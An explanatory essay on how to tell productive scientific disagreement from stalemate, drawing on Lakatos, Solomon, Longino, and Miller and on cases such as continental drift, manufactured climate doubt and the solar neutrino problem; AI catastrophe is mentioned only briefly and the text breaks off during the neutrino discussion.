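# How to Tell Productive Scientific Disagreement from Stalemate, and What the Dispute over AI Catastrophe Shows

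## What separates productive disagreement from stalemate

Scientific disagreement occurs when competent researchers hold incompatible views on a question in their own field. It can come from conflicting data or doubts about methods, but Lamers, Boyack and colleagues (2021) note in *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature* that it more often comes from differences in interpretation. Some disagreements end with a single experiment, while others last for decades. An outsider who depends on the field, such as a patient or a legislator, usually cannot judge the technical arguments and sees only that the experts contradict one another. That person needs to know whether the field is making progress or is stuck.

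The dispute over atoms, retold in Scientific American's *What It Means When Scientists Disagree*, illustrates how hard it is to tell productive disagreement from stalemate at the time. John Dalton proposed at the beginning of the 19th century that matter consists of atoms, and chemists soon adopted the idea because it made sense of chemical reactions. In 1900 many physicists still regarded atoms as a useful fiction. They had no evidence against atoms, but they wanted direct evidence of the kind they had elsewhere in physics. An observer then would have seen no end to the dispute, but it was settled in less than ten years. Albert Einstein calculated how a visible particle should move if unseen atoms were striking it, Jean Perrin ran the experiment and saw the predicted motion, and almost every physicist except Ernst Mach accepted that atoms were real.

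The article advises laypeople to wait, since such disagreements usually resolve themselves. That is little help when people have to act sooner. In the dispute over AI catastrophe (human extinction or comparable harm caused by artificial intelligence), for example, companies and governments are making decisions now.

### Definitions

Dissensus is lasting disagreement among competent researchers on a question in their field. It is productive when pursuing rival views improves the community's evidence, tests or theories, and a stalemate when the positions persist but the rivalry no longer leads to such improvements. Both terms apply to a particular period of a dispute, so the same dispute can be a stalemate for twenty years and productive afterwards.

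Productive disagreement need not end in agreement. In *Epistemology, Controversies, and Pragmatics*, the philosopher Dascal distinguishes polemics that an accepted procedure can settle, such as a proof or a repeated experiment, from polemics over attitudes and preferences, which no such procedure can settle and which tend to return under other topics. Between them Dascal places "controversies", which start from a specific problem and spread to methods and basic assumptions. Dascal considers a controversy productive if it clarified the problem, exposed a difficulty in the methods or redirected research, even if the parties still disagree at the end. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) argues similarly that deep disagreements between equally competent scientists can force each side to refine its theory and extend what the theory implies about observable facts. Under the definition above, clarification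 alone is a borderline case, which counts as productive if it leads to a better test or a revised theory.

Some evidence that this happens comes from adversarial collaborations, in which researchers with opposing views design and run a study together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) reports a survey and interviews with 29 scholars from 13 such projects. The most common outcome was a deeper understanding of the problem, with no clear winner. But all 29 had completed their projects, so the survey cannot show how often such attempts break down.

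The length of a dispute is easy to confuse with its productivity. About sixty years passed between Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift and its almost universal adoption in modified form. According to Dascal, the decisive evidence came from paleomagnetism, a different discipline from the one in which Wegener had made most of his argument. But a short exchange can be worthless. American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* (2025) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote that the time spent on published replies and rejoinders "would have been better spent doing something else".

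Kahneman was also appalled by the acrimony of such exchanges, but a disagreement can be both bitter and productive. Rivals may run better experiments to defeat each other, while a courteous debate can go on for years without progress. Productivity also does not depend on which side is right. The physicists who doubted atoms were wrong, but their demand for direct evidence set the standard that Perrin's experiment met.

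### Four proposed markers

A marker is an observable feature of a dispute that is more common in productive disagreements than in stalemates. Four possible markers have a long history in philosophy and the study of judgment. Here, a camp is a group of researchers who share a position, and a surprise is an outcome that a person or theory had given a low probability in advance.

- The rival camps make different predictions that a test could check.
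- The disagreement narrows as evidence arrives.
- Each side engages the other's strongest work.
- People change their minds after surprises.

The emphasis on prediction goes back to Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory is a conjecture that observation could refute. He wanted scientists to try to refute their theories and drop those that failed. Working scientists often keep a theory despite contrary results, and Imre Lakatos tried to explain when this is reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* describes his account as a radical revision of Popper's criterion. Lakatos judged whole research programmes, each with a "hard core" of claims that its members do not give up and a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses that they adjust when results go against them. A programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to predictions of new facts and some of these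 come true. It is degenerating if the adjustments repeatedly fail to do this. In the text available as *Science as Successful Prediction*, Lakatos wrote that an acceptable theory "leads to the discovery of novel facts". Popper and Lakatos were assessing theories and programmes. When the marker applies their idea to a pair of camps, the predictions must also differ, because two camps can both predict well and still have nothing to test against each other.

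The idea of convergence comes from Charles Sanders Peirce, who argued in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878) that inquiry will drive investigators who start from opposed views towards the same conclusion. Peirce was describing the long run, and a narrowing of disagreement over a few years is much weaker than the convergence he described.

In *On Liberty* (1859), the classic source on engaging with opponents, John Stuart Mill held that people who know only their own side of a case know little even of that, and that they should hear the opposing arguments from those who believe them. Helen Longino later made responsiveness to criticism a condition of objectivity in science. Dellsén and Baghramian's overview in *Disagreement in Science* describes a similar, more recent argument by Jamie Shaw. Shaw concludes that the real fault in the manufactured doubt about climate change is that the climate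 "skeptics" do not critically engage with the other side's positions, not that the doubt is manufactured.

Probability theory recommends changing one's mind after a surprise, and Bayes' rule (explained below) makes that recommendation exact. In forecasting tournaments, participants who revised their probabilities more often also tended to be more accurate. The matter is less simple for scientific communities. Cocchiaro and Trpin (2025) point out in *The puzzle of scientific disagreement* that scientists often keep their views when equally competent colleagues disagree, and that philosophers of science often defend this as good for progress. Dellsén and Baghramian describe a computer simulation by Carlos Santana in which communities with some stubborn members were more likely to find the correct theory within a time limit. The drawback, according to Wu and O'Connor (2022) in *How Should We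 Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, is that whatever keeps a range of approaches alive can also delay agreement on a theory that works. Dellsén and Baghramian credit Dunja Šešelja with a partial solution, which is to separate belief from pursuit, so that a scientist can keep working on a theory while no longer thinking it the likelier one. A lack of conversions is therefore weaker evidence of stalemate than it looks, especially if the holdouts are still producing experiments.

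No canonical list of markers exists. Lamers and colleagues note that there is no widely accepted framework for conceptualizing scientific disagreement. In The HPS Podcast's *Haixin Dang on 'Disagreement in Science'*, the philosopher says that the field has neither very good definitions of agreement and disagreement nor a way to measure their degree. The episode's introduction adds that nobody has studied well which kinds of disagreement help. Even the scientists in a dispute cannot always pinpoint the claim that divides them, and Weinberger and Bradley (2020) discuss such cases in *Making Sense of Non-Factual Disagreement in Science*.

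### What a marker must do

A useful marker has to be visible before anyone knows how the dispute ends, and that is hard to achieve. Lakatos denied that science has any "instant rationality" and held that a programme's condition becomes clear only in hindsight, because it can recover after a long unproductive period. Paul Feyerabend asked "why not wait a bit longer?" and pointed out that the possibility of recovery made Lakatos's criterion nearly useless as a guide to action.

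Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, responds by adding a neutral third state, stagnation. A programme stagnates if its members themselves regard the lack of empirical progress as a problem, no rival is doing better, the obstacle is an outside limit such as cost or available technology, and the question is too important to abandon. Branahl's examples come from fundamental physics. Stagnation requires that there be no promising competitor, so it applies to a dispute between two active camps only by analogy. The analogy is still useful, because a dispute may stand still when nobody can yet build the instrument that would test it. Such a dispute is a stalemate under the definition used here, but no one is at fault, and it may become productive within a year of the instrument's arrival.

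The other requirement is that the marker be more common in productive disagreements than in stalemates. If both camps in nearly every dispute cite data, then the sight of camps citing data tells an observer nothing. Bayes' rule, named after the 18th-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, turns this into arithmetic. A credence is the probability that a person assigns to a claim. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. For a dispute that must be either productive or a stalemate, the rule reads:

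odds of "productive" after seeing the marker = odds before × (share of productive disputes with the marker ÷ share of stalemates with the marker)

Suppose that a marker appears in 80% of productive disputes and 40% of stalemates, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 2. An observer who starts with a 50% credence that a dispute is productive has odds of 1 to 1. Seeing the marker raises those odds to 2 to 1, a credence of 67%. The marker is absent from 20% of productive disputes and 60% of stalemates, a ratio of one third, so its absence lowers the same observer's credence from 50% to 25%. The result also depends on the initial credence, since an observer who starts at 20% reaches only 33% after seeing the marker.

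Four markers of this strength, all present, would give odds of 16 to 1, or a credence of 94%, but only if they were independent of one another both among productive disputes and among stalemates. They probably aren't, because camps that make sharp rival predictions will also produce more surprises, and so more occasions for people to change their minds. In the extreme case where the four markers always occur together, seeing all four is no more informative than seeing one, and the credence stays at 67%.

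### The problem of hindsight

The 80% and 40% figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real shares. Most of what people believe about markers rests on case histories chosen by someone who already knew the outcome. Pitt (2001) describes the general problem in *The Dilemma of Case Studies*. If philosophers pick a case because it illustrates their point, they may have fitted the history to the point. If they start from the case, "it is unreasonable to generalize from one case or even two or three". Scholl, Nickelsen and Räz reply to Pitt in *Why the dilemma of case studies misses the point* and look for an explicit method of relating history to philosophy. In summarizing the dilemma, they call the first problem selection bias, the usual statistical term.

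The bias affects the evidence for markers in two ways. Historians write more about disputes that ended in a discovery than about stalemates, so the share of stalemates that had the marker is less certain than the share of productive disputes that did. A historian who knows the outcome will also recognize a decisive prediction more easily in the winning side's work. If the true share among stalemates were 60% rather than 40%, the ratio would fall from 2 to 1.33, and the marker would raise a credence of 50% only to 57%.

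### Attempts at systematic tests

In the 1980s Larry Laudan, Arthur Donovan, Rachel Laudan and others set out to test philosophers' theories of scientific change against history. According to a seminar handout by Perry (2022), *Laudan, Laudan, Donovan, Ch 1 of Scrutinizing Science*, they complained that historically minded philosophers had used history to illustrate their models but had never tested them systematically. The group split the theories into separate claims, put them in roughly neutral language, and compared them with a range of case studies. Perry questions the restriction to the physical sciences and the use of a single author for each case. James T. Cushing compared some of the claims with recent theoretical physics and concluded that such testing "may be largely inconclusive". The project studied scientific change in general and did not compare productive disputes with stalemates.

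The sociologists Shwed and Bearman (2012), in *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, come closer. They measure how strongly a field's citation network divides into clusters, and take weakening divisions as a sign of growing consensus. They find three patterns over time. In a spiral, recent answers quickly lead to new questions, as in climate research. In a cycle, work stagnates around old questions, as in research on smoking in the 1950s. In a flat pattern, researchers keep responding to irrelevant criticism from outside, as in research on autism and vaccines. The spiral and the cycle look much like productive disagreement and stalemate. But the choice of cases has the weakness just described. A project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, lists six cases that people now regard as settled and two that were still contested. Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012), in *Detecting Communities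 through Network Data*, also dispute what the method detects. They argue that unless it separates negative from positive citations, its clusters represent specialized subfields, not contending groups. Shwed and Bearman answer that sorting citations this way needs expert judgment, which their procedure was meant to avoid.

Other tools measure how much disagreement or consensus a literature contains. Lamers and colleagues searched more than four million articles for phrases that signal disagreement, and found disagreement in about 0.31% of sentences that cite other work, according to the study's 2021 preprint. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) uses language models to track changes in opinion about the mechanisms of high-temperature superconductivity. Neither measure distinguishes productive disagreement from stalemate.

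Studies of related questions have used better designs. In *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse*, Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2023) followed 28,504 biomedical subfields, measured how far each one's findings had spread beyond closely connected authors and topics, and checked whether citations to it later collapsed. The odds of collapse were 74% higher for subfields whose spread among authors was one standard deviation below average than for those one standard deviation above. The limited spread came before the collapse, and the sample included both subfields that collapsed and subfields that did not. However, the study defined collapse as a loss of attention, which can happen to good research.

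*Detecting signal from science* (Belikov, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2020) compared individual published claims about which genes activate or inhibit others with the results of a large automated experiment. Claims supported by many independent research communities were more likely to be correct, while the prestige of journals and scientists was not associated with correctness. For interactions that the experiment confirmed, the paper's model ranked a claim with the right direction (activation or inhibition) above one with the wrong direction about three times in four. It did little better than chance at identifying which interactions were real.

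A comparable study of the four markers would list disputes that were open at some past date, have people who did not know the outcomes score each marker from documents of that time, and compare the scores with what each dispute later produced. No such study appears to exist, so any likelihood ratio for the markers is for now a judgment based on case histories.

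## What philosophers require of legitimate dissent

Philosophers of science have written less about what makes disagreement productive than about which dissenting views a scientific community should take seriously and support. Dissent that deserves this treatment is legitimate, but it may not be productive, since a reasonable minority view can go decades without yielding results. Even a badly motivated attack can provoke useful research. The philosophers' criteria are still relevant to the markers of productive disagreement, because a dispute is unlikely to produce much if one side has nothing to contribute.

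### Solomon's social empiricism

In *Social Empiricism* (2001), Miriam Solomon counted a scientific practice as rational if it led to empirical success or truth, even if the scientists involved reasoned poorly. According to Rolin and Wray's *Social Empiricism and Science Policy* (2008), she meant by empirical success predicting new phenomena, explaining known ones, and controlling or manipulating natural processes.

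A "decision vector" is anything that influences which theory a scientist chooses. Solomon introduced the term to replace "biasing factor", which implies that the influence is harmful. Empirical decision vectors, such as striking data or a theory's ability to generate novel predictions, lead scientists to prefer theories with empirical success. All others are non-empirical. They include conservatism, competitiveness, peer pressure and deference to authority, but also elegance and simplicity. The same influence can help or harm. A desire for fame, for example, leads some scientists to raise their standards and others to commit fraud.

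On this account, dissent is appropriate when three conditions hold:

- Each competing theory has some empirical success that its rivals lack.
- Empirical decision vectors favor the theories in proportion to their empirical successes.
- Non-empirical decision vectors favor all the theories with some success equally.

Suppose one theory accounts for six results and its rival for three others. Empirical influences should then draw scientists to the more successful theory about twice as strongly. Other influences, such as pride and patronage, should favor neither theory on balance. If the most powerful professor in the field backs one theory, something of similar strength, perhaps national rivalry, should pull towards the other. The numbers are only illustrative, since real successes do not come in equal units. Consensus becomes appropriate only when one theory has all the successes in the field,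 all nine in this example. A theory with no successes does not deserve pursuit.

The conditions apply to the community because they concern how it divides its work. In *It Isn't The Thought That Counts* (2001), Solomon argues that when the evidence is inconclusive, clear thinking can show only that several theories deserve pursuit, not how many people should work on each. If all scientists weighed the evidence impartially and reached the same verdict, they might all join the leading theory and leave its rivals' successes undeveloped. People with different biases may divide the work better. Solomon therefore asks only that each scientist work on a theory with some empirical success. She does not expect a good division to arise by itself, since there is "no invisible hand of reason", and she assigns the task of correcting the division to those who control grants, prizes and conferences.

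Early genetics is her example of a division that went partly wrong. Mendelian geneticists attributed control of the cell to its chromosomes, but they could not explain how cells with the same chromosomes become as different as nerve and muscle. Embryologists and many European biologists pursued alternatives, and some of their research later helped explain how cells regulate their genes. In the United States, however, support from industry and the eugenics movement favored the Mendelians, as did the ideological appeal of a dominant nucleus. According to Solomon, findings by Barbara McClintock and Ruth Sager took many years to enter the consensus, and geneticists lost sight of some of Sonneborn's work altogether.

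Rolin and Wray accept that bias sometimes helps a community, but they deny that this is a reason to place no limits on bias in individuals. That would follow only if bias always helped, and Solomon herself says it doesn't. They prefer the philosopher Michael Williams's rule that people may hold a view by default, but have a duty to defend or revise it once someone challenges it with an appropriate argument. A group can delegate that duty to one of its members. Rolin and Wray argue that without this duty, a community could distribute its research effort well and still become fragmented and stagnant. Such a community might meet all three of Solomon's conditions and still be in a stalemate.

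They also doubt that anyone could apply the conditions. Scientists seldom report the non-empirical influences on their choices, and those with ties to industry may conceal them. One of Solomon's own examples is the religious belief of the captain of the *Beagle*, which she thinks played a role in Charles Darwin's acceptance of natural selection. No funding agency could have measured or balanced that influence. Solomon acknowledges that identifying decision vectors is among the hardest problems for her account.

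### Continental drift as a test

The dispute over continental drift is Solomon's best-known case. Wegener and his supporters pointed to matching geology in South America and southern Africa, related fossils across the Southern Hemisphere, and signs that regions had once had very different climates, but they lacked a workable mechanism. Wegener proposed that rigid continents moved through the ocean floor, which critics argued was physically impossible. Some opponents of drift explained mountains by the shrinking of a cooling Earth, and some explained the shared fossils by land bridges that had since sunk.

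The evidence did not settle the matter, but geologists tended to take sides. Supporters of drift often had field experience in the Southern Hemisphere. Opponents often followed Charles Lyell's tradition of explaining geology by gradual change, or admired the mathematical skill of Harold Jeffreys, a British critic of drift. Arthur Holmes, who worked on radioactivity, came to favor drift partly because it offered a way for heat to escape from the Earth's interior. His 1944 textbook, which argued that convection currents moved the continents, became the standard one in English outside the United States, and British geologists who later helped develop plate tectonics learned geology from it.

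Solomon concludes that taking sides was "a fruitful distribution of research effort". Each camp had some successes, and non-empirical influences affected both. Šešelja (2026), in *Scientific Disagreements*, judges the same history much less favorably. North American scientists ridiculed continental drift and did not tolerate research on it, so the work largely stopped for 30 years, and the disagreement set inquiry back.

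The two verdicts conflict less if they refer to different communities. Worldwide, drift kept enough supporters for Holmes to train a generation in it, while in North America non-empirical influences worked strongly against it. Solomon's conditions do not specify which community to assess. It is also uncertain how much North American tolerance would have sped up the acceptance of drift, because the decisive evidence came from the ocean floor, where detailed magnetic surveys began only after the Second World War.

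That evidence came from volcanic rock, which records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools. The field reverses from time to time, so if new crust forms at a mid-ocean ridge and moves away on both sides, the sea floor should have matching stripes of normal and reversed magnetism on either side of the ridge. Surveys found such stripes, and the idea of a fixed ocean floor could not explain them as well. A full theory still had to link the widening of the oceans to the motion of the whole crust. In Physics Today's *Plate tectonics holds lessons for today's debates about human-induced climate change*, the historian Naomi Oreskes credits more than two dozen scientists with that work.

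Geologists accepted continental drift at different times and for different reasons. According to Solomon, specialists in rock magnetism tended to accept it first, followed by oceanographers, seismologists, stratigraphers and finally continental geologists. Many found data from their own subfield more convincing than data they had only read about. Peer pressure and visual presentations at international conferences also helped. Some researchers whose own results had seemed to contradict drift held out longer. By the mid-1960s plate tectonics had successes in every relevant branch, so even a geologist who gave too much weight to one kind of evidence would choose it. Solomon infers that the community chose the theory for its general success, although no individual had weighed all the evidence.

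Oreskes challenged this history in *The Devil is in the (historical) details* (2008). She argued that plate tectonics did not meet Solomon's standard for consensus, and that perhaps no theory in the history of science has. According to Wesloh's seminar presentation on the article, which has the same title, plate tectonics still left open questions about the Earth's internal structure and strength, and did not explain some persistent features of the continents. Oreskes also objected that Solomon had ignored earlier historical work on how evidence and social factors combine, and had praised dissent without considering its use as a political tool against evidence on tobacco and climate.

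Solomon replied in the same year that the goal of her account is scientific success, not consensus in itself. If so, a standard that theories almost never reach does no harm, because it means only that some work on alternatives is nearly always worthwhile. According to the abstract of *Commentary from Miriam Solomon* (2022), she regards dissent as normal and thinks support for each position should ideally be proportional to its relative empirical success. A chapter that builds on her work, *Dissensus in science as a fact and as a norm* (2013), maintains that dissensus can persist despite a pull towards resolving it.

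But whether the drift case meets Solomon's standard depends on which version of the standard is used. Wesloh points out that in 1994 Solomon required only that the chosen theory have "greater empirical success", whereas in 2001 she required it to have all the successes. The consensus of the 1960s was clearly appropriate by the 1994 standard, but by the 2001 standard it was premature and Oreskes is right that Solomon's own model case fails.

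Solomon responded to the political use of dissent by saying that nobody needs to favor dissent in general, and that productive dissent develops empirical successes that other theories lack. By this standard, a campaign that only casts doubt is not productive. Wesloh asks how anyone could recognize productive dissent except in hindsight. Lakatos's critics raised the same difficulty about progressive programmes.

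### Longino's requirements

Helen Longino looks instead at how the parties treat each other's criticism. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002) she requires a scientific community to have public venues for criticism, to take up that criticism, to share publicly recognized standards, and to give its members equal intellectual authority, tempered by differences in expertise. Attempts to separate good dissent from bad have most often used the requirements of uptake and shared standards. A community has reason to stop listening to dissenters who ignore every reply and repeat their claims, or who accept no standard by which others could judge those claims.

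Philosophers argue for uptake because background assumptions determine what counts as evidence for a theory. Rolin and Wray cite Longino's example of research that assumes human behavior is of two types, masculine and feminine. Scientists who make this assumption look for differences between men and women and pay less attention to variation among individuals. A critic who does not share the assumption can expose it when more data of the same kind would not.

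Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue that neither requirement reliably identifies the dissent that scientists may disregard. Miller (2021), in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, reports the main difficulties. Someone has to decide whether the dissenters have ignored a criticism, and their opponents are not neutral. Someone also has to decide when the community has answered enough and may move on. Shared standards are also hard to apply, because the parties may disagree about whether a researcher followed a rule correctly or whether a pattern is signal or noise. They may also agree that accuracy and simplicity both matter but weigh them differently. Almost everyone meets a standard as general as "respect the evidence," but making the standard highly specific may exclude a newcomer with a better method.

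Kirstin Borgerson has defended Longino by separating the certainty needed for action from the certainty needed for knowledge. If governments could act before scientists had answered every objection, companies would have less to gain from manufacturing objections. Miller replies that Longino's account still needs a way to determine when a community may close a question despite constant criticism.

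De Melo-Martín and Intemann, however, want criteria that reliably catch bad dissent and spare legitimate dissent, because institutions might act against the people those criteria identify. A marker of stalemate can be less reliable, so failure to answer criticism can be evidence of stalemate even where it would be a poor reason to exclude anyone.

### Criteria based on risk

In 2015 Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed a different way to identify detrimental dissent. Their account uses the idea of inductive risk, the risk that comes from accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. By Miller's account, they hold that dissent from a hypothesis is detrimental if it meets four conditions together:

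- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
- The dissenting research violates established conventional standards.
- The research shows intolerance for risks to industrial producers at the expense of risks to the public.
- The risks to producers and to the public fall largely on different parties.

The tobacco industry's long campaign to dispute the link between smoking and cancer fits all four criteria. Smokers and those around them became ill and died, the industry's research used dubious methods, the companies profited, and the public suffered most of the harm.

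De Melo-Martín and Intemann object that Biddle and Leuschner's conditions about producers miss other clear cases of harmful dissent. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or who question the safety of childhood vaccines, oppose the interests of drug companies. Climate policy hurts fossil fuel companies but helps producers of alternative energy, and Rajendra Pachauri was director of such a company while chairing the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The HIV and vaccine cases show that the conditions would miss much harmful dissent, but they do not refute Biddle and Leuschner, who offered the conditions as sufficient, not necessary. The climate example is weaker because having interests on both sides does not make the risks equal. Delay can protect oil revenue while most of the harm from error falls on the public.

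Miller tries to keep the reasoning behind the account but drop its focus on industry. On his version, dissent is inappropriate if a politically illegitimate process produced it or led to its adoption in public policy, if it would distribute the risks of error unjustly, or if it uses thresholds of evidence outside an acceptable range.

Miller explains the last of these with statistical significance. At the conventional threshold of 5%, a test for an effect that does not exist gives a false alarm about one time in 20. Miller considers thresholds of 4.6% or 6% equally workable, and would sometimes allow 7% in tests of whether a substance is harmful, where the usual rule presumes safety. At 45%, almost half of such tests would give a false alarm, and scientists could no longer distinguish real effects from chance. Designing a study so that it can hardly produce an unwelcome result is also illegitimate.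 In one experiment on genetically modified corn, nearly all the ladybugs that ate it had died after eight days. In a later experiment, a researcher employed by the industry stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe for ladybugs.

The conditions about politics and fairness are less useful for judging whether a dispute is productive. An unjust distribution of risk does not make a theory false, and research on the theory might still yield better tests. Miller answers that value judgments influence the research itself, so flawed values lead to flawed claims. This argument is persuasive for choices such as how much evidence to demand, but less so for lobbying that begins after the research is complete, since it cannot alter existing data.

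Sometimes each side regards the other's policy as the unfair risk. HIV deniers, for example, attribute AIDS symptoms to the drugs that treat the disease, and South African President Thabo Mbeki based public health policy on their view. In such cases, Miller proposes relying on the view that is more likely to be based on knowledge. A consensus is probably based on knowledge if its members mean the same things by their terms and share basic assumptions, if it draws on varied evidence and methods, and if it includes people with different backgrounds, employers and politics. If money or personal investment best explains the remaining dissent, policymakers can discount it.

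This seems to conflict with Solomon's view, which does not fault scientists for having personal motives when the theory they work on is successful. Holmes's attachment to his own research on radioactivity helped draw him to continental drift. But fossils and matching rocks also supported drift, so his motives were not the best explanation of the whole position. The two accounts disagree more when a theory has little success and gets most of its support from a sponsor with a stake in it. Solomon would still allow the theory some attention because of that small success, while Miller would let policymakers disregard it.

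### Manufactured doubt about climate science

Climate science is the hard case because both sincere doubters and a paid campaign have opposed it. The philosopher Wayne Myrvold writes that the petroleum industry sponsored disinformation on climate, and that some of the public relations firms involved had earlier worked on the tobacco industry's campaign about second-hand smoke. Such a campaign succeeds if the public believes that scientists are still divided, even if it establishes no rival theory.

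The table applies the main criteria to such a campaign. It does not apply to every scientist who has questioned a particular climate result.

| Criterion | Does the campaign fail it? | Could the campaign imitate success? |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct empirical success (Solomon) | Yes, if it only attacks the consensus | In part: it can fit a story to known data, but it cannot make a new prediction come true |
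| Equal non-empirical influences (Solomon) | Probably, if industry money supplies most of the support | Yes, by hiding the funding |
| Uptake of criticism (Longino) | Yes, if refuted claims return unchanged | Yes, by publishing replies and altering the wording |
| Shared standards (Longino) | Unclear, since it can claim to apply the same standards more strictly | Yes |
| Public bears the producers' risks (Biddle and Leuschner) | Yes, if delay protects fossil fuel revenue | Hardly, since the actual risks do not depend on what it says |
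| Workable thresholds of evidence (Miller) | Yes, if no attainable evidence would satisfy it | In part: it can name a threshold and later raise it |
| Interests best explain the dissent (Miller) | Yes, if the doubt depends on the funding more than on the evidence | In part, by recruiting independent-looking experts |

Criteria that depend on manners or stated principles are easy to imitate. Longino's requirement of uptake is especially easy to imitate, because a well-funded group can answer every criticism at length without changing its conclusion. Its opponents must then either keep replying indefinitely or appear to refuse debate. Shaw's charge that climate "skeptics" do not engage critically with the other side's positions is sound if it concerns the content of their replies, but counting those replies would not reveal the problem.

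Oreskes suggests looking instead for bad faith combined with a financial conflict of interest. De Melo-Martín and Intemann respond that scientists have many motives for doing research and that bad faith is hard to judge. Oreskes herself accepts that industry-funded research can be valuable if the researchers disclose their conflicts and submit to proper scrutiny. Miller concludes that her criterion therefore depends on the norms of criticism and has the same problems as Longino's.

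A successful new prediction is much harder to fake than an explanation of known facts, but Solomon's definition of empirical success includes both. A sponsored group could attribute past warming to the sun, match part of the temperature record and claim an empirical success. It would have a harder time if it had to state in advance which future measurements the sun-driven account predicts and the mainstream account does not.

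### What the criteria can diagnose in a live dispute

These criteria are most useful for finding specific faults. An observer can check whether a camp has explained or predicted anything, whether it has named evidence that would count against its position, and whether a study stopped just before an unwelcome result. Funding records and hiring patterns may show that money or prestige supports only one theory, although many other influences will stay hidden.

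Miller's best-explanation test is harder to use when a field has no consensus. Each camp can attribute the other's views to money, status or ideology, and each may be partly right. When the dispute is about events that have not yet happened, neither camp can point to successes in predicting them. Observers then have to consider how well each camp has predicted related events, and the camps may disagree about which events are related.

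The continental drift case also shows a gap in Solomon's account. Both sides had some empirical successes in 1930, and both still had some in the late 1950s, so by her conditions the dissent was broadly appropriate throughout. Yet little drift research took place in North America for most of that time, and the dispute was producing decisive evidence within a few years of the new ocean surveys. Her conditions concern the balance of support at one moment, but an observer has to follow changes over time to detect a stalemate.

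Solomon also does not require individuals to change their minds. Scientists may hold firm against equally competent peers as long as the community divides its work well. Her account also does not require rivals to engage with each other in print or design experiments together. Longino's requirements do cover exchange, but they do not require it to lead to a test.

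## Rival predictions that a test can tell apart

Two camps can answer each other's criticism for years without anyone running a test, and a test can separate them only if they expect it to come out differently. The marker is present when

- the camps give clearly different probabilities to an observation,
- researchers can make the observation soon, and
- both camps accept in advance what would count as making it.

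Likelihood ratios show how different the probabilities need to be for a test to distinguish two views. If one camp gives an outcome an 80% chance and the other gives it 20%, the outcome favors the first camp's view by 4 to 1, and its absence favors the other view just as strongly. With probabilities of 55% and 45%, either result would favor one view by only about 1.2 to 1. With probabilities of 1% and 0.1%, the outcome would favor one view by 10 to 1, but even the camp that thinks it more likely expects it only once in 100 times, and its absence would be almost no evidence for either view.

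How soon a test must produce a result depends on who needs the answer. Physicists may be content to wait ten years for a detector, while a regulator has to decide next year. It also matters that the camps agree in advance on how to interpret the results, because otherwise either camp can always blame an unwelcome result on the instrument or the sample.

### Lakatos's programmes

This marker comes from Lakatos's distinction between progressive research programmes, which successfully predict new facts, and degenerating ones, which do not. One of his examples of progress was Edmond Halley's use of Newton's theory to calculate when a comet would return. The comet reappeared in 1758, as Halley had predicted.

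Another case shows that a programme can recover after a barren period, as Feyerabend argued against Lakatos. William Prout proposed in 1815 that the atomic weight of every element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chemists repeatedly measured chlorine's at about 35.5, and most gave up the idea. In the 20th century physicists discovered that natural chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37, so Prout had been nearly right. A chemist who called the programme degenerating in 1890 would have been right about its condition but wrong to infer that it had no future. Using the marker does not lead to that inference, because its absence today is no reason to abandon a theory.

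### The solar neutrino problem

Nuclear reactions in the Sun produce neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything. In the 1960s Raymond Davis set out to count them with a tank of about 600 tonnes of dry-cleaning fluid in the Homestake gold mine in South Dakota. Occasionally a neutrino turns a chlorine atom in the fluid into radioactive argon, and Davis flushed out the argon and counted its decays. John Bahcall calculated how many he should find. Davis's first results, in 1968, were well below the prediction, and over the life of the experiment he found about a third of the expected number.

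Some physicists doubted that anyone could reliably recover a few dozen atoms from such a tank, but Davis added known small amounts of argon and recovered them. That left two main explanations. The first was that the solar models might be wrong. The reactions that produce the most energetic neutrinos are so sensitive to temperature that a core a few percent cooler would account for the shortfall. The second was that neutrinos might change type on the way to Earth, a possibility Bruno Pontecorvo had already suggested. Of the three known types (electron, muon and tau), the Sun produces only electron neutrinos, and Davis's tank could detect only those, so it would have missed any that had changed.

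Both explanations predicted too few electron neutrinos, so counting more electron neutrinos could not easily show which was right. Later detectors in Japan, Russia and Italy also found shortfalls, but of different sizes. According to the 2001 paper *Neutrino Observations from the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory*, the detectors were sensitive to different energies, and either incomplete solar models or neutrinos changing type could explain the pattern. By then, measurements of sound waves inside the Sun had agreed closely with the solar models, which made a cooler core less plausible, but nobody had found the missing neutrinos.

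In the 1980s Herbert Chen proposed a detector that could test whether solar neutrinos change type. The detector, the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory, held 1,000 tonnes of heavy water two kilometers underground in an Ontario mine. The hydrogen in heavy water is deuterium, whose nucleus contains a proton and a neutron. A solar neutrino can interact with this nucleus in two useful ways. In the charged-current reaction, which only electron neutrinos can cause, the neutron becomes a proton and an electron flies out. In the neutral-current reaction, the nucleus splits into its proton and neutron, and all three types of neutrino are equally likely to cause this. Physicists could therefore measure both the electron neutrinos and the total in the same tank. *Latest News from SNO* explains that the standard solar model predicts a negligible number of other types from the Sun, so a total larger than the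 electron count means that neutrinos have changed type.

| Explanation | Electron neutrinos | Total of the three types |
|---|---|---|
| Solar models predict too many neutrinos | Below the models' prediction | Equally far below it |
| Electron neutrinos change into the other known types | Below the prediction | In line with it |
| Electron neutrinos change into an undetectable "sterile" type | Below the prediction | Equally far below it |

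The test could have settled the main question, but the last row shows an outcome that would have left it open. If both counts had been equally low, physicists could not have told whether the solar model was faulty or the neutrinos had changed into sterile neutrinos.

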